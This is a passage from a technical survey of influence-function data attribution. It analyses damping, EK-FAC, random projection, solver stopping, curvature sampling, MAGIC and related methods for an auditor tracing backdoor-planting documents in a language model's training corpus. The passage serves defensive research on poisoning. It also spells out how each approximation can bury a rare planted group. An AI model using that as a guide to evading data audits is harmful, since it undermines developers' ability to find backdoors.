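| 1,000,000,000 | K-FAC | 16,000,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

If two approximations both put the curvature along a direction below the damping constant, their damped scores there differ by less than a factor of two. Far below the constant, both scores are almost exactly the plain dot product of the gradients divided by $\gamma$, so re-estimating the eigenvalues gains nothing. This may be one reason Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement in attribution from the eigenvalue correction and used plain K-FAC. But they also compressed the gradients, which could hide a benefit.

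Better factors still matter when an approximation *overstates* the curvature. In another example from the previous section, EK-FAC's eigenvectors mixed the rare group with ordinary data, so the group's estimated curvatures were about 0.43 and 0.07. Damping of 0.001 hardly changes these values, so the EK-FAC score stays at about 12, while the damped exact score is 800.

Damping also benefits rare groups because it suppresses noise. Suppose sampling error can shift the estimated curvature of the 250 documents by up to 0.0002 in either direction. The score could then be anywhere between about 2,200 and 20,000 without damping, but would stay between about 690 and 950 with it. The damped score is always too low, but it is much more stable.

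For a ranking, that stability can matter more than the lost influence. In the previous section, K-FAC gave a score of a billion to an unrelated document with an input and a gradient that occurred nowhere else, compared with the group's 16 million. With damping of 0.001, the unrelated document scores 1 and the group's documents score 1,000, so a search now ranks the group above such coincidences.

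### Choosing the damping constant

Default damping constants vary widely between methods. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the defaults from the original papers, which range from 0 for TRAK to 0.01 for influence functions computed with conjugate gradients, an iterative solver. In one test, raising the constant for that solver from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The solver ran for only ten steps by default, and small damping slows its convergence, so some of the gain may have come from faster convergence.

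Wang, Deng and colleagues also prove that increasing damping from zero, at least up to some point, improves accuracy on a measure closely related to the LDS. The proof needs technical assumptions that they acknowledge do not always hold, and it also assumes that the query comes from a distribution similar to that of the training data. A prompt that triggers a backdoor resembles only a tiny part of the training data, so an auditor cannot rely on the result for such a prompt.

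Few people can afford to retrain enough models to tune damping by the LDS. Wang, Deng and colleagues offer a rule that needs no retraining. For a query gradient $\nabla f$ and an empirical Fisher matrix $\tilde F$, compute

$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\, t_3}}, \qquad t_k = \nabla f^\top (\tilde F + \gamma I)^{-k} \tilde F\, \nabla f,$$

and choose the $\gamma$ at which the average of $\xi$ over a set of validation queries is closest to 0.5. In their experiments this generally gave an LDS well above that of zero damping, and often close to the best. Setting $\gamma$ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently at any of the five quantiles they tried. But ordinary queries dominate the average, so they determine the damping for everything else. For a query whose gradient lies along a single eigenvector, $\xi$ equals 1 at every level of damping, and the rule provides no guidance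 at all.

Another rule sets the damping constant $\gamma$ by how long the model trained. In $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent covers about $1 - e^{-\eta K \lambda}$ of the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature $\lambda$. If a model has covered a fifth of the distance along a rare group's direction, removing one of the group's documents moves the model only about a fifth as far in that direction as the undamped influence formula predicts. Setting $\gamma = 1/(\eta K)$ roughly reproduces this shrinkage, so damping corrects for training that stopped before reaching a minimum.

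Wang and colleagues, in their work on inverse Hessian-vector products, took their damping from SOURCE, which applies this rule to segments of the training run. The constants were large compared with the share of any small group. If each example in a group has a curvature of 1 along a direction that no other data use, the group keeps half its influence when its share of the data equals the damping constant:

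| Training data | Examples | Damping | Group size that keeps half its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease measurements | 5,280 | 0.00091 | 5 |
| MNIST digits | 6,144 | 0.0052 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | 0.014 | 43 |
| WikiText-2 sequences | 4,656 | 0.011 | 51 |

The curvature per example in a real network may be far from 1, so the group sizes are only rough. The rule may also damp too much, for two reasons. SOURCE divided training into three segments, so the MNIST constant is about three times what the whole run would give. Language models also usually train with Adam, which learns rare words faster than gradient descent does, so they may have finished learning along directions where the rule treats learning as unfinished.

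Weight decay also justifies some damping. It penalises large parameters during training, which amounts to a prior belief that they are small, and this penalty adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the true Hessian. In the MNIST experiment, the constant was 0.001, about a fifth of the damping.

With EK-FAC, an auditor may be able to use much less damping. In tests on image generators, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that almost any sufficiently small damping constant worked reasonably well with EK-FAC, but TRAK often failed completely if the constant was too small. These were again average results on random subsets of the data.

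An auditor can try several values of the damping $\gamma$. Most of the computation in a search goes into the training gradients, and the auditor can reuse these with several inverse products for one query, each computed with a different $\gamma$. Documents that rise in the ranking as damping falls depend on flat directions. They may be rare causes or products of noise, and reading them is an easy way to start telling which.

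### Stopping an iterative solver early

Iterative solvers avoid K-FAC's assumptions, but they add damping of their own if they stop too soon. The method that Koh and Liang used in 2017 repeats the update

$$v_{j+1} = v_j + \alpha\big(\nabla f - (G + \gamma I)\, v_j\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If it starts from zero, its component along eigenvector $k$ after $J$ steps is

$$q_k \cdot \frac{1 - \big(1 - \alpha(\lambda_k + \gamma)\big)^J}{\lambda_k + \gamma} \;\approx\; \frac{q_k}{\lambda_k + \gamma + \frac{1}{\alpha J}}.$$

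Stopping after $J$ steps therefore acts roughly like additional damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. For example, without explicit damping, a direction whose curvature equals $1/(\alpha J)$ keeps 63 percent of its influence, while the formula on the right gives 50 percent.

The sharpest direction limits the step size, because $\alpha$ must stay below $1/(\lambda_{\max} + \gamma)$ to guarantee convergence. If the largest eigenvalue is 9, a step size of 0.1 is allowed. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps. At that step size, this would add implicit damping of 0.002, and the 250 documents in a million would keep only about 12 percent of their influence even with $\gamma = 0$. Keeping 90 percent would take about 92,000 steps, or about 92 million for 250 documents in a billion.

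An auditor could easily miss this problem, because the solver converges quickly along the sharp directions and then seems to level off. Wang and colleagues also found that the LDS depended strongly on the step size. The best step size was 1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

### ASTRA: starting from EK-FAC and correcting it

Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called ASTRA. It multiplies each update by the damped inverse of the EK-FAC matrix $P$:

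$$v_{j+1} = v_j + \alpha\,(P + \tilde\gamma I)^{-1}\big(\nabla f - (\tilde G_j + \gamma I)\, v_j\big).$$

Here $\tilde G_j$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix estimated on a small random batch of training data, and $\tilde\gamma$ is the damping added to $P$. If the iteration starts from zero with a step size of 1 and $\tilde\gamma = \gamma$, the first step produces exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct that answer using the actual Gauss-Newton matrix, including the curvature between layers. If $P$ matched $G$ perfectly, all directions would converge at the same speed, including flat ones, which otherwise converge more slowly. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

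Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on seven tasks, including regression, image classification and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For each task they retrained between 1,000 and 10,000 models on random halves of the data. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every case. It reached about 0.5 in many settings with a single model, and averaging influence scores over several models often raised this to 0.6.

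ASTRA's largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images, where the LDS was 0.6 for ASTRA with averaging over several models and 0.25 for influence functions with EK-FAC. If the 0.25 comes from a single model, averaging explains part of the gap. Convolutional layers are also hard for EK-FAC, which needs two further assumptions about how gradients vary across an image. The gap is therefore probably smaller for language models, which consist mainly of ordinary linear layers. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, most of ASTRA's advantage appeared only after averaging, which suggests that randomness in training limited accuracy more than curvature did.

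ASTRA used the same damping as EK-FAC in these comparisons. It approximates the damped inverse more accurately, but it cannot restore influence that damping removes.

It may also be slow to correct EK-FAC's worst errors on rare data. In the example where EK-FAC gives the group a score of 12 instead of 800, the effective curvature along the group's direction is about 0.01 after preconditioning, whereas a perfect preconditioner would make it 1. With the step size of 0.01 that Wang and colleagues used in their convergence tests, 200 steps would raise the score only to about 28. The error in typical directions could vanish long before the group's score changed much, and a progress curve would not reveal this.

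Wang and colleagues ran the experiment described in the introduction, in which keeping only high-curvature directions lowered the LDS, on classifiers trained on 6,144 images from MNIST or FashionMNIST. They lowered the damping to 0.0001, about a fiftieth of its usual value, so that flat directions would have a visible effect. They also measured the LDS as the solver ran. With the plain solver, which does not use EK-FAC, the high-curvature directions converged first, and the LDS kept rising as the flatter ones converged.

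Lowering the damping also matters for small groups in a dataset of this size. If a single image had a direction to itself, with a curvature of 1, it would keep 62 percent of its influence at a damping of 0.0001 but only 3 percent at 0.0052. The experiment does not identify which images used the flat directions, so these directions could matter because of many typical images rather than a few unusual ones.

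### Keeping only the sharpest directions

Some earlier methods deliberately discarded flat directions. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) used Arnoldi iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian. Each product moves closer to the directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, so the products can be used to estimate those eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. Schioppa and colleagues ran 200 iterations, kept the top 10 to 100 or so eigenvectors, and computed influence only within their span. This was thousands of times faster than the earlier solver and made influence functions practical for models with up to 300 million parameters and datasets of up to 100 million examples.

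Truncation can reduce a rare group's influence scores more than damping does. With damping of 0.001, the 250 documents still score 800 and may rank near the top. If truncation drops their direction, they score exactly zero.

Truncation assumes that errors matter less where eigenvalues are small. This holds for average training loss, but not necessarily for the query an auditor is studying. To a first approximation, retraining without a document minimises a quadratic function of the change in the parameters. This function measures average training loss, and Schioppa and colleagues prove that an error of size $\varepsilon$ along eigenvector $k$ raises it by only $\varepsilon^2 \lambda_k / 2$. Removing one of the 250 documents moves the parameters by 0.004 along the group's direction. Ignoring this movement adds only 0.000000002 to the quadratic function, but misses the whole effect on a query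 that depends on that direction.

Their other argument is stronger. If the error in the estimated Hessian is random and favours no direction, the variance of the inverse product along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is proportional to $1/\lambda_k^2$, so the flattest directions are the noisiest. Schioppa and colleagues also tried finding the largest eigenvalues of the inverse, which belong to the flattest directions, and got worse results.

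Schioppa and colleagues tested truncation on a network with about 3,000 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST after 20 percent of the images had been given random labels. They searched for mislabelled images by ranking the images by their influence on themselves. With enough eigenvectors, truncation found the mislabelled images more accurately than the exact Hessian did, probably because the exact Hessian had eigenvalues close to zero. In a larger network with 800,000 parameters, random projections that ignored curvature did slightly better than truncation. The mislabelled images were not rare, since they made up about a fifth of the training set, and large gradients may have made them easy to find, as in Zhu and Cangelosi's ranking of digits. Success on this task therefore does little to justify using truncation to search for planted documents.

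### Random projection

TRAK and similar methods multiply every gradient by a random matrix $S$ with far fewer rows than the model has parameters. They then compute influence from the short vectors:

$$\tilde\tau = (S\nabla f)^\top \big(S G S^\top + \gamma I\big)^{-1} (S\nabla L).$$

Researchers usually justify random projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that projecting $n$ vectors onto roughly $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions changes the distances between them by at most a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. Projection also preserves plain inner products well. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that preserving distances and inner products is not enough, because influence depends on the inverse of a matrix, and projection changes that matrix.

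Suppose that ordinary data have a curvature of 1 along each of 10,000 directions, and that only the 250 documents have gradients along one further direction. A random projection onto 4,096 dimensions typically changes the inner product of two unit gradients by only about 0.02. But after projection the 10,000 directions span all 4,096 dimensions, so the ordinary data have curvature along every direction, including the group's. The group's expected score therefore falls from 4,000 to about 0.7, even though the inner products are nearly correct.

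Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, projection preserves influence exactly if it never merges two directions along which the data have curvature. Otherwise, they cannot guarantee any bound on the relative error. The guarantee therefore requires at least as many projected dimensions as the rank of the curvature matrix. In large models, this rank is often close to the number of training examples.

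With damping, the requirement depends instead on the *effective dimension*:

$$d_\gamma = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \gamma}.$$

The quantity $d_\gamma$ is the sum of the shares of influence that damping keeps. Hu and colleagues prove that on the order of $d_\gamma / \varepsilon^2$ projected dimensions are enough for an error of at most $\varepsilon \sqrt{\tau_0(g,g)\,\tau_0(q,q)}$, where $\tau_0(g,g)$ and $\tau_0(q,q)$ are the undamped influences of the training gradient and the query gradient on themselves. Because $d_\gamma$ can be far smaller than the rank, projection is practical for large models.

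The guarantee is weak for rare data because rare directions add little to the same sum. With damping of 0.001, a direction used by a quarter of the corpus adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension, while the direction of the 250 documents adds 0.2 in a corpus of a million and 0.00025 in a corpus of a billion. Hu and colleagues explain that the projection does not have to preserve a direction accurately if its curvature is far below the damping.

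The permitted error also grows as a group becomes rarer. For the 250 documents in a million, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is a tenth of 4,000, or 400, which is half the damped score of 800. For the same 250 documents in a billion, it is 400,000, while the damped score is only 1,000. These are worst-case limits and the actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee an accurate score for a rare group.

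Projection can also create influence where there is none. Any part of the query gradient that lies along directions where the training data have no curvature should contribute nothing to the influence of a training example. After projection, that part can overlap with training gradients, an error that Hu and colleagues call *leakage*. Leakage shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the number of projected dimensions $m$ grows. An unusual query's gradient may have a larger part in these zero-curvature directions than a typical query's, so an auditor should expect more leakage.

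In experiments with 5,000 training images, the error began to fall at about $d_\gamma$ projected dimensions, but getting close to the best LDS required 10 to 100 times as many. Strong damping made projection more accurate, but the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate damping constant. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the damping first, using a small validation set and a large projection, and then reducing the number of dimensions.

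Choosing the projection dimension without retuning the damping can be misleading. Park and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS sometimes fell as they added dimensions, even though a larger projection loses less information. Wang, Deng and colleagues traced this to damping that was too weak for the larger matrix. Once they tuned the damping, adding dimensions raised the LDS.

### Estimating curvature from a sample

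A pattern that never appears in the curvature sample cannot affect the estimate. Suppose that a pattern occurs once in every 100 million tokens and an auditor estimates curvature from 20 million tokens, about as many as Merullo and colleagues used for OLMo-2. The chance that the pattern appears at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-8})^{20{,}000{,}000} \approx 18\%.$$

For a curvature of 1 at each occurrence along a direction that no other data use, the possible results are:

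| Pattern in the sample | Probability | Estimated curvature | Score without damping | Score with damping of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 82% | 0 | Undefined | 1,000 |
| Present once | 16% | 0.00000005 | 20 million | 1,000 |
| Correct value, for comparison | | 0.00000001 | 100 million | 1,000 |

When the pattern is absent from the sample, the result depends on how the method handles a direction with zero estimated curvature. An ordinary inverse does not exist. A pseudoinverse leaves out such directions, so it gives the group a score of zero, as truncation does. Damping multiplies the gradients by $1/\gamma$, the largest factor it allows. When the pattern appears once, the curvature estimate is five times too high, because the expected number of occurrences in a sample of this size is only 0.2.

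With damping, all three cases give almost the same score. Chance variation in sampling hardly matters at this level of rarity, because damping has already replaced the true curvature. A larger sample would improve the score only if the auditor also reduced the damping. The group can still rank highly if its gradients match the query, but its score no longer reflects how many similar documents there are, so it can't be used to predict the effect of deleting one.

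Tests with typical data overstate how well small samples preserve the influence of rare examples. Schioppa and colleagues found mislabelled images about equally well whether they used 512 examples or the full dataset for each multiplication by the Hessian. But they used only the Hessian's largest eigenvalues, which are the easiest to estimate from few examples.

Iterative methods also sample the training data. For GPT-2, ASTRA took 300 steps with 16 sequences each, and the total of 4,800 was ample for a training set of 4,656 sequences. With the same settings and a corpus of a million documents, the solver would have a 30 percent chance of drawing none of a given set of 250 rare documents.

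Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the curvature on the same sample that they searched. To test factual knowledge, they took five million sentences and added every sentence known to support the fact being tested. The supporting sentences therefore made up a larger share of the sample than of the full corpus. An auditor looking for unknown documents cannot add them to the sample this way.

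An auditor who suspects a particular trigger phrase could search the corpus for it, include every match in the curvature sample, and give each match a smaller weight so that the matches count in proportion to their true share of the corpus. This would give the group its correct average curvature without a sample of billions of tokens. It would not help if the trigger were unknown or took many different forms.

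### Adding query-like data

TrackStar puts data resembling the query into the curvature estimate directly. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed it to search a corpus of 160 billion tokens for the sources of facts known to a model with eight billion parameters. It projects each gradient onto 65,536 dimensions and uses the matrix

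$$R = w R_{\text{eval}} + (1 - w) R_{\text{train}},$$

where $R_{\text{train}}$ comes from the gradients of training examples and $R_{\text{eval}}$ from those of the queries. The weight $w$ on the queries was 0.90 in one set of experiments and 0.99 in another.

Chang and colleagues added $R_{\text{eval}}$ to reduce the weight of a question template that all their queries shared. With the training gradients alone, many of their top results merely imitated the template's wording, such as "is located in the following country". Adding $R_{\text{eval}}$ raised the curvature along the template's direction, which reduced its weight in the scores. They chose $w$ so that about 1,000 of the 65,536 gradient components lost weight in this way. Adding $R_{\text{eval}}$ also gives some curvature to any direction that the queries use, so it looks like a remedy for patterns missing from the sample, although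 they intended it for the opposite problem.

For an auditor, the effect depends on which queries go into $R_{\text{eval}}$. Suppose every query triggers the same backdoor and has a gradient of length 1 along the rare group's direction. With $w = 0.9$, the curvature there rises from 0.00025 to about 0.9, so the inverse multiplies gradients in that direction by 1.1 instead of 4,000. The backdoor then counts as part of the template. If only one query in a thousand triggers it, the curvature is about 0.0009 and the multiplier is about 1,100.

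TrackStar also scales each corrected gradient to length 1, so higher curvature along the group's direction would not affect a document whose gradient lies entirely along that direction. Most documents also contain ordinary text, and for them the higher curvature shrinks the group's part of the gradient, so the ordinary parts dominate the comparison. An auditor using this method should therefore mix the suspicious prompts with many harmless ones in the same format, so that the correction removes the format's contribution to the gradient but keeps the trigger's.

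## What influence functions miss even with exact curvature

The errors described so far all come from approximating the curvature matrix. But even with the exact matrix, an influence score measures only the effect of a tiny change in the weight given to training data. The auditor extrapolates linearly from that to estimate the effect of removing the data entirely. The estimate is usually close for one document among many similar ones. It can be badly wrong for a whole rare group, because the formula keeps the curvature fixed even though removing the group also removes the curvature it contributed.

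### Removing a group also removes its curvature

Suppose that a model outputs a single parameter $\theta$, and that only ten training examples affect it, all with a target of 1. Training minimises squared loss plus a ridge penalty, which pulls the parameter towards 0:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2.$$

The minimum is at $\theta = 10/11$, or 0.909. The Hessian is 11, with 1 from each of the ten examples and 1 from the penalty. Each example has a gradient of $10/11 - 1 = -1/11$, so the influence function predicts that removing one example changes $\theta$ by $-1/121$, and that removing all ten changes it by $-10/121$, to 0.826. But removing all ten would leave only the penalty, and $\theta$ would fall to 0. The real change is eleven times the predicted one, even though the Hessian is exact.

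A *Newton step* avoids this error by using the curvature of the data that remain. If $T$ is the set of removed examples, $H_T$ their contribution to the Hessian and $g_i$ their gradients, it estimates the new parameters as

$$\theta_T \approx \theta^\star + (H - H_T)^{-1} \sum_{i \in T} g_i.$$

With all ten examples gone, $H - H_T$ is 1 and the step is $-10/11$, which gives exactly 0. A Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic. The gap between the two estimates widens as more of the group is removed:

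| Examples removed | True value (Newton step) | Influence function | Rescaled influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.835 | 0.827 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.826 | 0.818 |

If the loss is quadratic and a group supplies a share $s$ of the curvature along its direction, the true effect of removing the group is $1/(1-s)$ times the prediction. The ten examples supply 10/11 of the curvature, so the true effect is 11 times the prediction. The 250 documents in a million contribute an average curvature of 0.00025. If ordinary data add 0.001 along the same direction, the group's share is 20 percent and the true effect is 1.25 times the prediction. If the only other curvature is 0.00001 from weight decay, the group's share is 96 percent and the true effect is 26 times the prediction.

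Damping makes this worse. With a damping constant of 0.001, which is not used in training, the predicted effect of removing the 250 documents is 126 times too small. A Newton step with the same damping still underestimates the effect by a factor of 101, because the damping replaces the curvature that removing the group should have eliminated.

The ten examples still rank correctly against each other, because their gradients are identical and the formula understates their effects equally. Rankings of groups are less reliable. Suppose another group supplies 1 percent of the curvature along its own direction and has a predicted effect of 0.1. Its true effect is 0.101. The influence function ranks this group above the ten examples, whose combined predicted effect is 0.083, even though removing the ten would change the output nine times as much.

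### Leverage and rescaled influence functions

A Newton step requires a new inverse for every set of documents that an auditor wants to test. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a compromise: compute a Newton step for the removal of each single example, then add up the results. In models such as logistic regression this takes hardly more computation than ordinary influence functions. The Hessian of one example there has the form $\beta_i x_i x_i^\top$, where $x_i$ is the input and $\beta_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, and the gradient is a multiple of $x_i$. A standard identity for such small changes to a matrix gives

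$$(H - \beta_i x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} g_i = \frac{1}{1 - h_i}\, H^{-1} g_i, \qquad h_i = \beta_i\, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i.$$

The example's *leverage*, $h_i$, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the curvature along the example's direction comes from that example. Leverage is low for an example with near-duplicates and close to 1 for an example that is alone in its direction.

Each of the ten examples has a leverage of 1/11, so the rescaling factor is 1.1. Rescaling makes the estimate exact for removing one example but barely improves it for removing all ten. The correction shrinks as the group grows. If 250 documents share a direction that nothing else uses, each has a leverage of about 1/250, and rescaling raises its score by only 0.4 percent. The method therefore helps with a single odd example, but hardly at all with a group of examples that resemble each other.

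Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the methods on five classification tasks: dogs and fish, cats and dogs, trucks and automobiles, spam and ordinary email, and natural and artificial sounds. They trained logistic regressions on fixed features and removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training data, choosing some subsets at random and others by similarity. The rescaled estimates were nearly always close to the results of actual retraining, while influence functions typically underestimated the effects. The datasets had between 1,600 and 9,600 examples and between 512 and 3,294 features. When such a model has no regularisation and fewer parameters than examples, its leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage in the email dataset could be as high as 0.8. Influence functions did well only when examples greatly outnumbered features or regularisation was strong.

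These results also help explain why Koh and colleagues found in 2019 that influence functions rank groups of examples well but underestimate their effects. If all examples have similar leverage, the missing factor is nearly constant, so the ranking stays correct. On the cats and dogs data, the ranking was wrong, and the relation between predicted and actual effects depended on how the groups had been chosen.

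In a test that resembles an auditor's search, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled test image to the truck and automobile data, such as an automobile labelled "truck", and estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that image. Influence functions tended to underestimate the change, and rescaling brought the estimates much closer to the actual change. But the test removed only one example, which is the case that rescaling handles best. An attacker who planted several near-copies would lower the leverage of each. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

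Their theory has the same gap. Its bound on the difference between the rescaled estimate and a Newton step assumes that the loss is convex and that different examples overlap little, and near-duplicates violate the second assumption. With the penalty counted as an eleventh loss term, the bound covers removing at most five of the ten examples.

In a later paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the errors grow. They analysed logistic regression with $n$ examples and $d$ normally distributed features, where $d$ and the number of removed examples $k$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. Up to logarithmic factors, the average errors for random subsets scale as

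$$\text{Newton step: } \frac{kd}{n^2}, \qquad \text{influence function: } \frac{k^{1/2} d^{3/2}}{n^2} \quad \text{if } d \gg k.$$

The Newton step is then more accurate by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$, or 10 for $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$. They also show that, for the worst possible choice of removed examples, rescaled influence functions come almost as close to retraining as Newton steps do. This result doesn't cover rare groups of near-duplicates that have a direction to themselves, because normally distributed features spread the examples over all directions and the data contain no such group.

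For random subsets, they recommend also multiplying the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$, because removing a random fraction of the data lowers the curvature everywhere by about that fraction. For 250 documents in a million, this factor is 1.00025. When researchers compute the LDS on random halves of the data, the factor is exactly 2 for every subset, so the LDS is the same whether or not a method includes it.

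Because a neural network's loss is not convex, the main theorem of Rubinstein and Hopkins shows only that the loss on the remaining data has a local minimum near the Newton step. It does not show that training would end there.

### What practical estimates approximate instead of retraining

By 2022, several researchers had concluded that influence functions fail in neural networks because the scores disagreed with retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts:

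- Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the influence formula describes changes near the trained ones.
- Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters.
- Training usually stops early, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula is a first-order approximation.
- The solver only approximates the inverse product.

In networks of several kinds, the first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement. They are differences in what is being estimated, so a better matrix or solver would not remove them. Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that practical estimates do approximate, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). For the removal of example $z_m$ from a model with trained parameters $\theta^s$, it is

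$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta, \theta^s) - \frac{1}{N} L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

The term $D_i$ penalises changes to the model's prediction on training example $i$. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimising it amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels. The second term offsets the removed example's effect on the parameters, and the third is damping. The PBRF therefore starts from the trained model, increases the loss on one example, and otherwise changes as little as possible. Grosse and colleagues later validated EK-FAC against this kind of target.

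Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples from MNIST, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three ways of computing the change in test loss. The rank correlations were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
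| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Twenty removals give only rough correlations, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large to be noise. The agreement also depends on removing only a small share of the training examples. The first-order error rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed a larger percentage.

They argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the approximation they use to estimate it. The choice of quantity matters to an auditor because the documents that created a behaviour may no longer be needed to maintain it.

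The ten examples show this if we drop the ridge penalty. Training from $\theta = 0$ then ends at $\theta = 1$, where every gradient is zero, so all ten influence scores are zero. Retraining from scratch without the examples would leave $\theta$ at 0, so they caused the whole behaviour. Training the finished model further without them would leave $\theta$ at 1, since no gradient moves it back toward 0. The PBRF also gives 1, so it too assigns the examples no effect.

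The same could happen in a language model if a few documents early in training push it abruptly towards one of two solutions and later data fit either. The final model would then keep the first solution, even if those documents no longer affect it. The PBRF would preserve that solution too, because it keeps the model close to its current predictions. A low score for an early document is therefore weak evidence that the document played no part in creating the behaviour.

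### SOURCE: following an example through training

One can estimate an example's effect during training by differentiating the training run itself, which is called *unrolling*. With plain gradient descent, an example used at step $k$ moves the parameters by the learning rate $\eta_k$ times its gradient, divided by the batch size. Each later step $j$ multiplies that movement by $I - \eta_j H_j$, where $H_j$ is the Hessian on the current batch. The sum of the resulting movements over all steps that use the example is its first-order effect on the final parameters. Unrolling involves no inverse matrix and does not require training to have reached a minimum.

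Later training erases an early parameter change quickly along sharp directions and slowly along flat ones. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 further steps, a change along a direction with curvature 0.01 shrinks to 0.005 percent of its size, while one along a direction with curvature 0.00025 keeps 78 percent. A rare group's effect can therefore last long after the model has trained on its documents if it lies along flat directions.

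Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every training step. When Bae and colleagues published SOURCE in 2024, the largest model they knew it had been applied to had 300,000 parameters. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. It computes how far an example moves the parameters in its own segment. For each later segment, it then multiplies the shift along each Hessian eigenvector by $e^{-\eta K \lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $K$ is the number of steps in that segment, and $\lambda$ is the curvature along that eigenvector. An auditor can therefore estimate the influence of a pretraining document even if the developer later fine-tuned the model on other data. Ordinary influence functions would have to assume that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets.

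With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. On GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues measured a moderate gain over influence functions with EK-FAC.

SOURCE still gets its curvature from EK-FAC, and wrong eigenvectors can also make it underestimate how much of a group's effect survives later training. In the earlier example in which EK-FAC hid a rare group, the group's gradient was split between two eigenvectors, along which ordinary data produced estimated curvatures of 0.43 and 0.07. Suppose the group appears only in the first stage of training, and the second stage consists of 1,000 steps on ordinary data with a learning rate of 0.1. The ordinary data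 have no curvature along the group's direction, so the group's effect survives in full, but SOURCE would calculate that less than 0.1 percent of it survives.

### MAGIC: the exact derivative

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the unrolled derivative exactly, without an approximate curvature matrix. It uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which steps backwards through training and recomputes earlier states from saved ones. For $T$ training steps, REPLAY needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps of computation and stores about $\log T$ states. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applies such derivatives to models with up to two billion parameters.

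MAGIC predicts how one model would have changed if it had been trained with the same initial parameters and data order but without some of the data. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best earlier method reached 0.25 on the classifier, and earlier methods did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also got the size of the changes nearly right, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude.

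*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) measured somewhat lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an LDS of 0.91 when 1 percent of the images were removed and 0.78 when 5 percent were removed. The LDS was above 0.99 at both percentages for a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories.

These results do not show that MAGIC can predict the effect of deleting a whole rare group, because it still extrapolates linearly. With the ridge penalty and training run to convergence, it would predict 0.826 for the ten examples, the same as the influence function. Without the penalty, suppose that each training step closes a tenth of the gap between $\theta$ and 1. After 10 steps $\theta$ is 0.65, and MAGIC predicts that removing the ten examples would lower it by 0.39. After 50 steps $\theta$ is 0.995, and the predicted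 drop is only 0.029, about 35 times too small. The prediction gets worse with more training because once the model has learned the group thoroughly, slightly reducing the group's weight hardly changes $\theta$.

Tests that remove random subsets would not reveal this error. The chance that a random 1 percent of a large dataset includes all ten members of a group is about $10^{-20}$. Removing nearly any such subset leaves most of the group in place, and a first-order estimate works well in that case.

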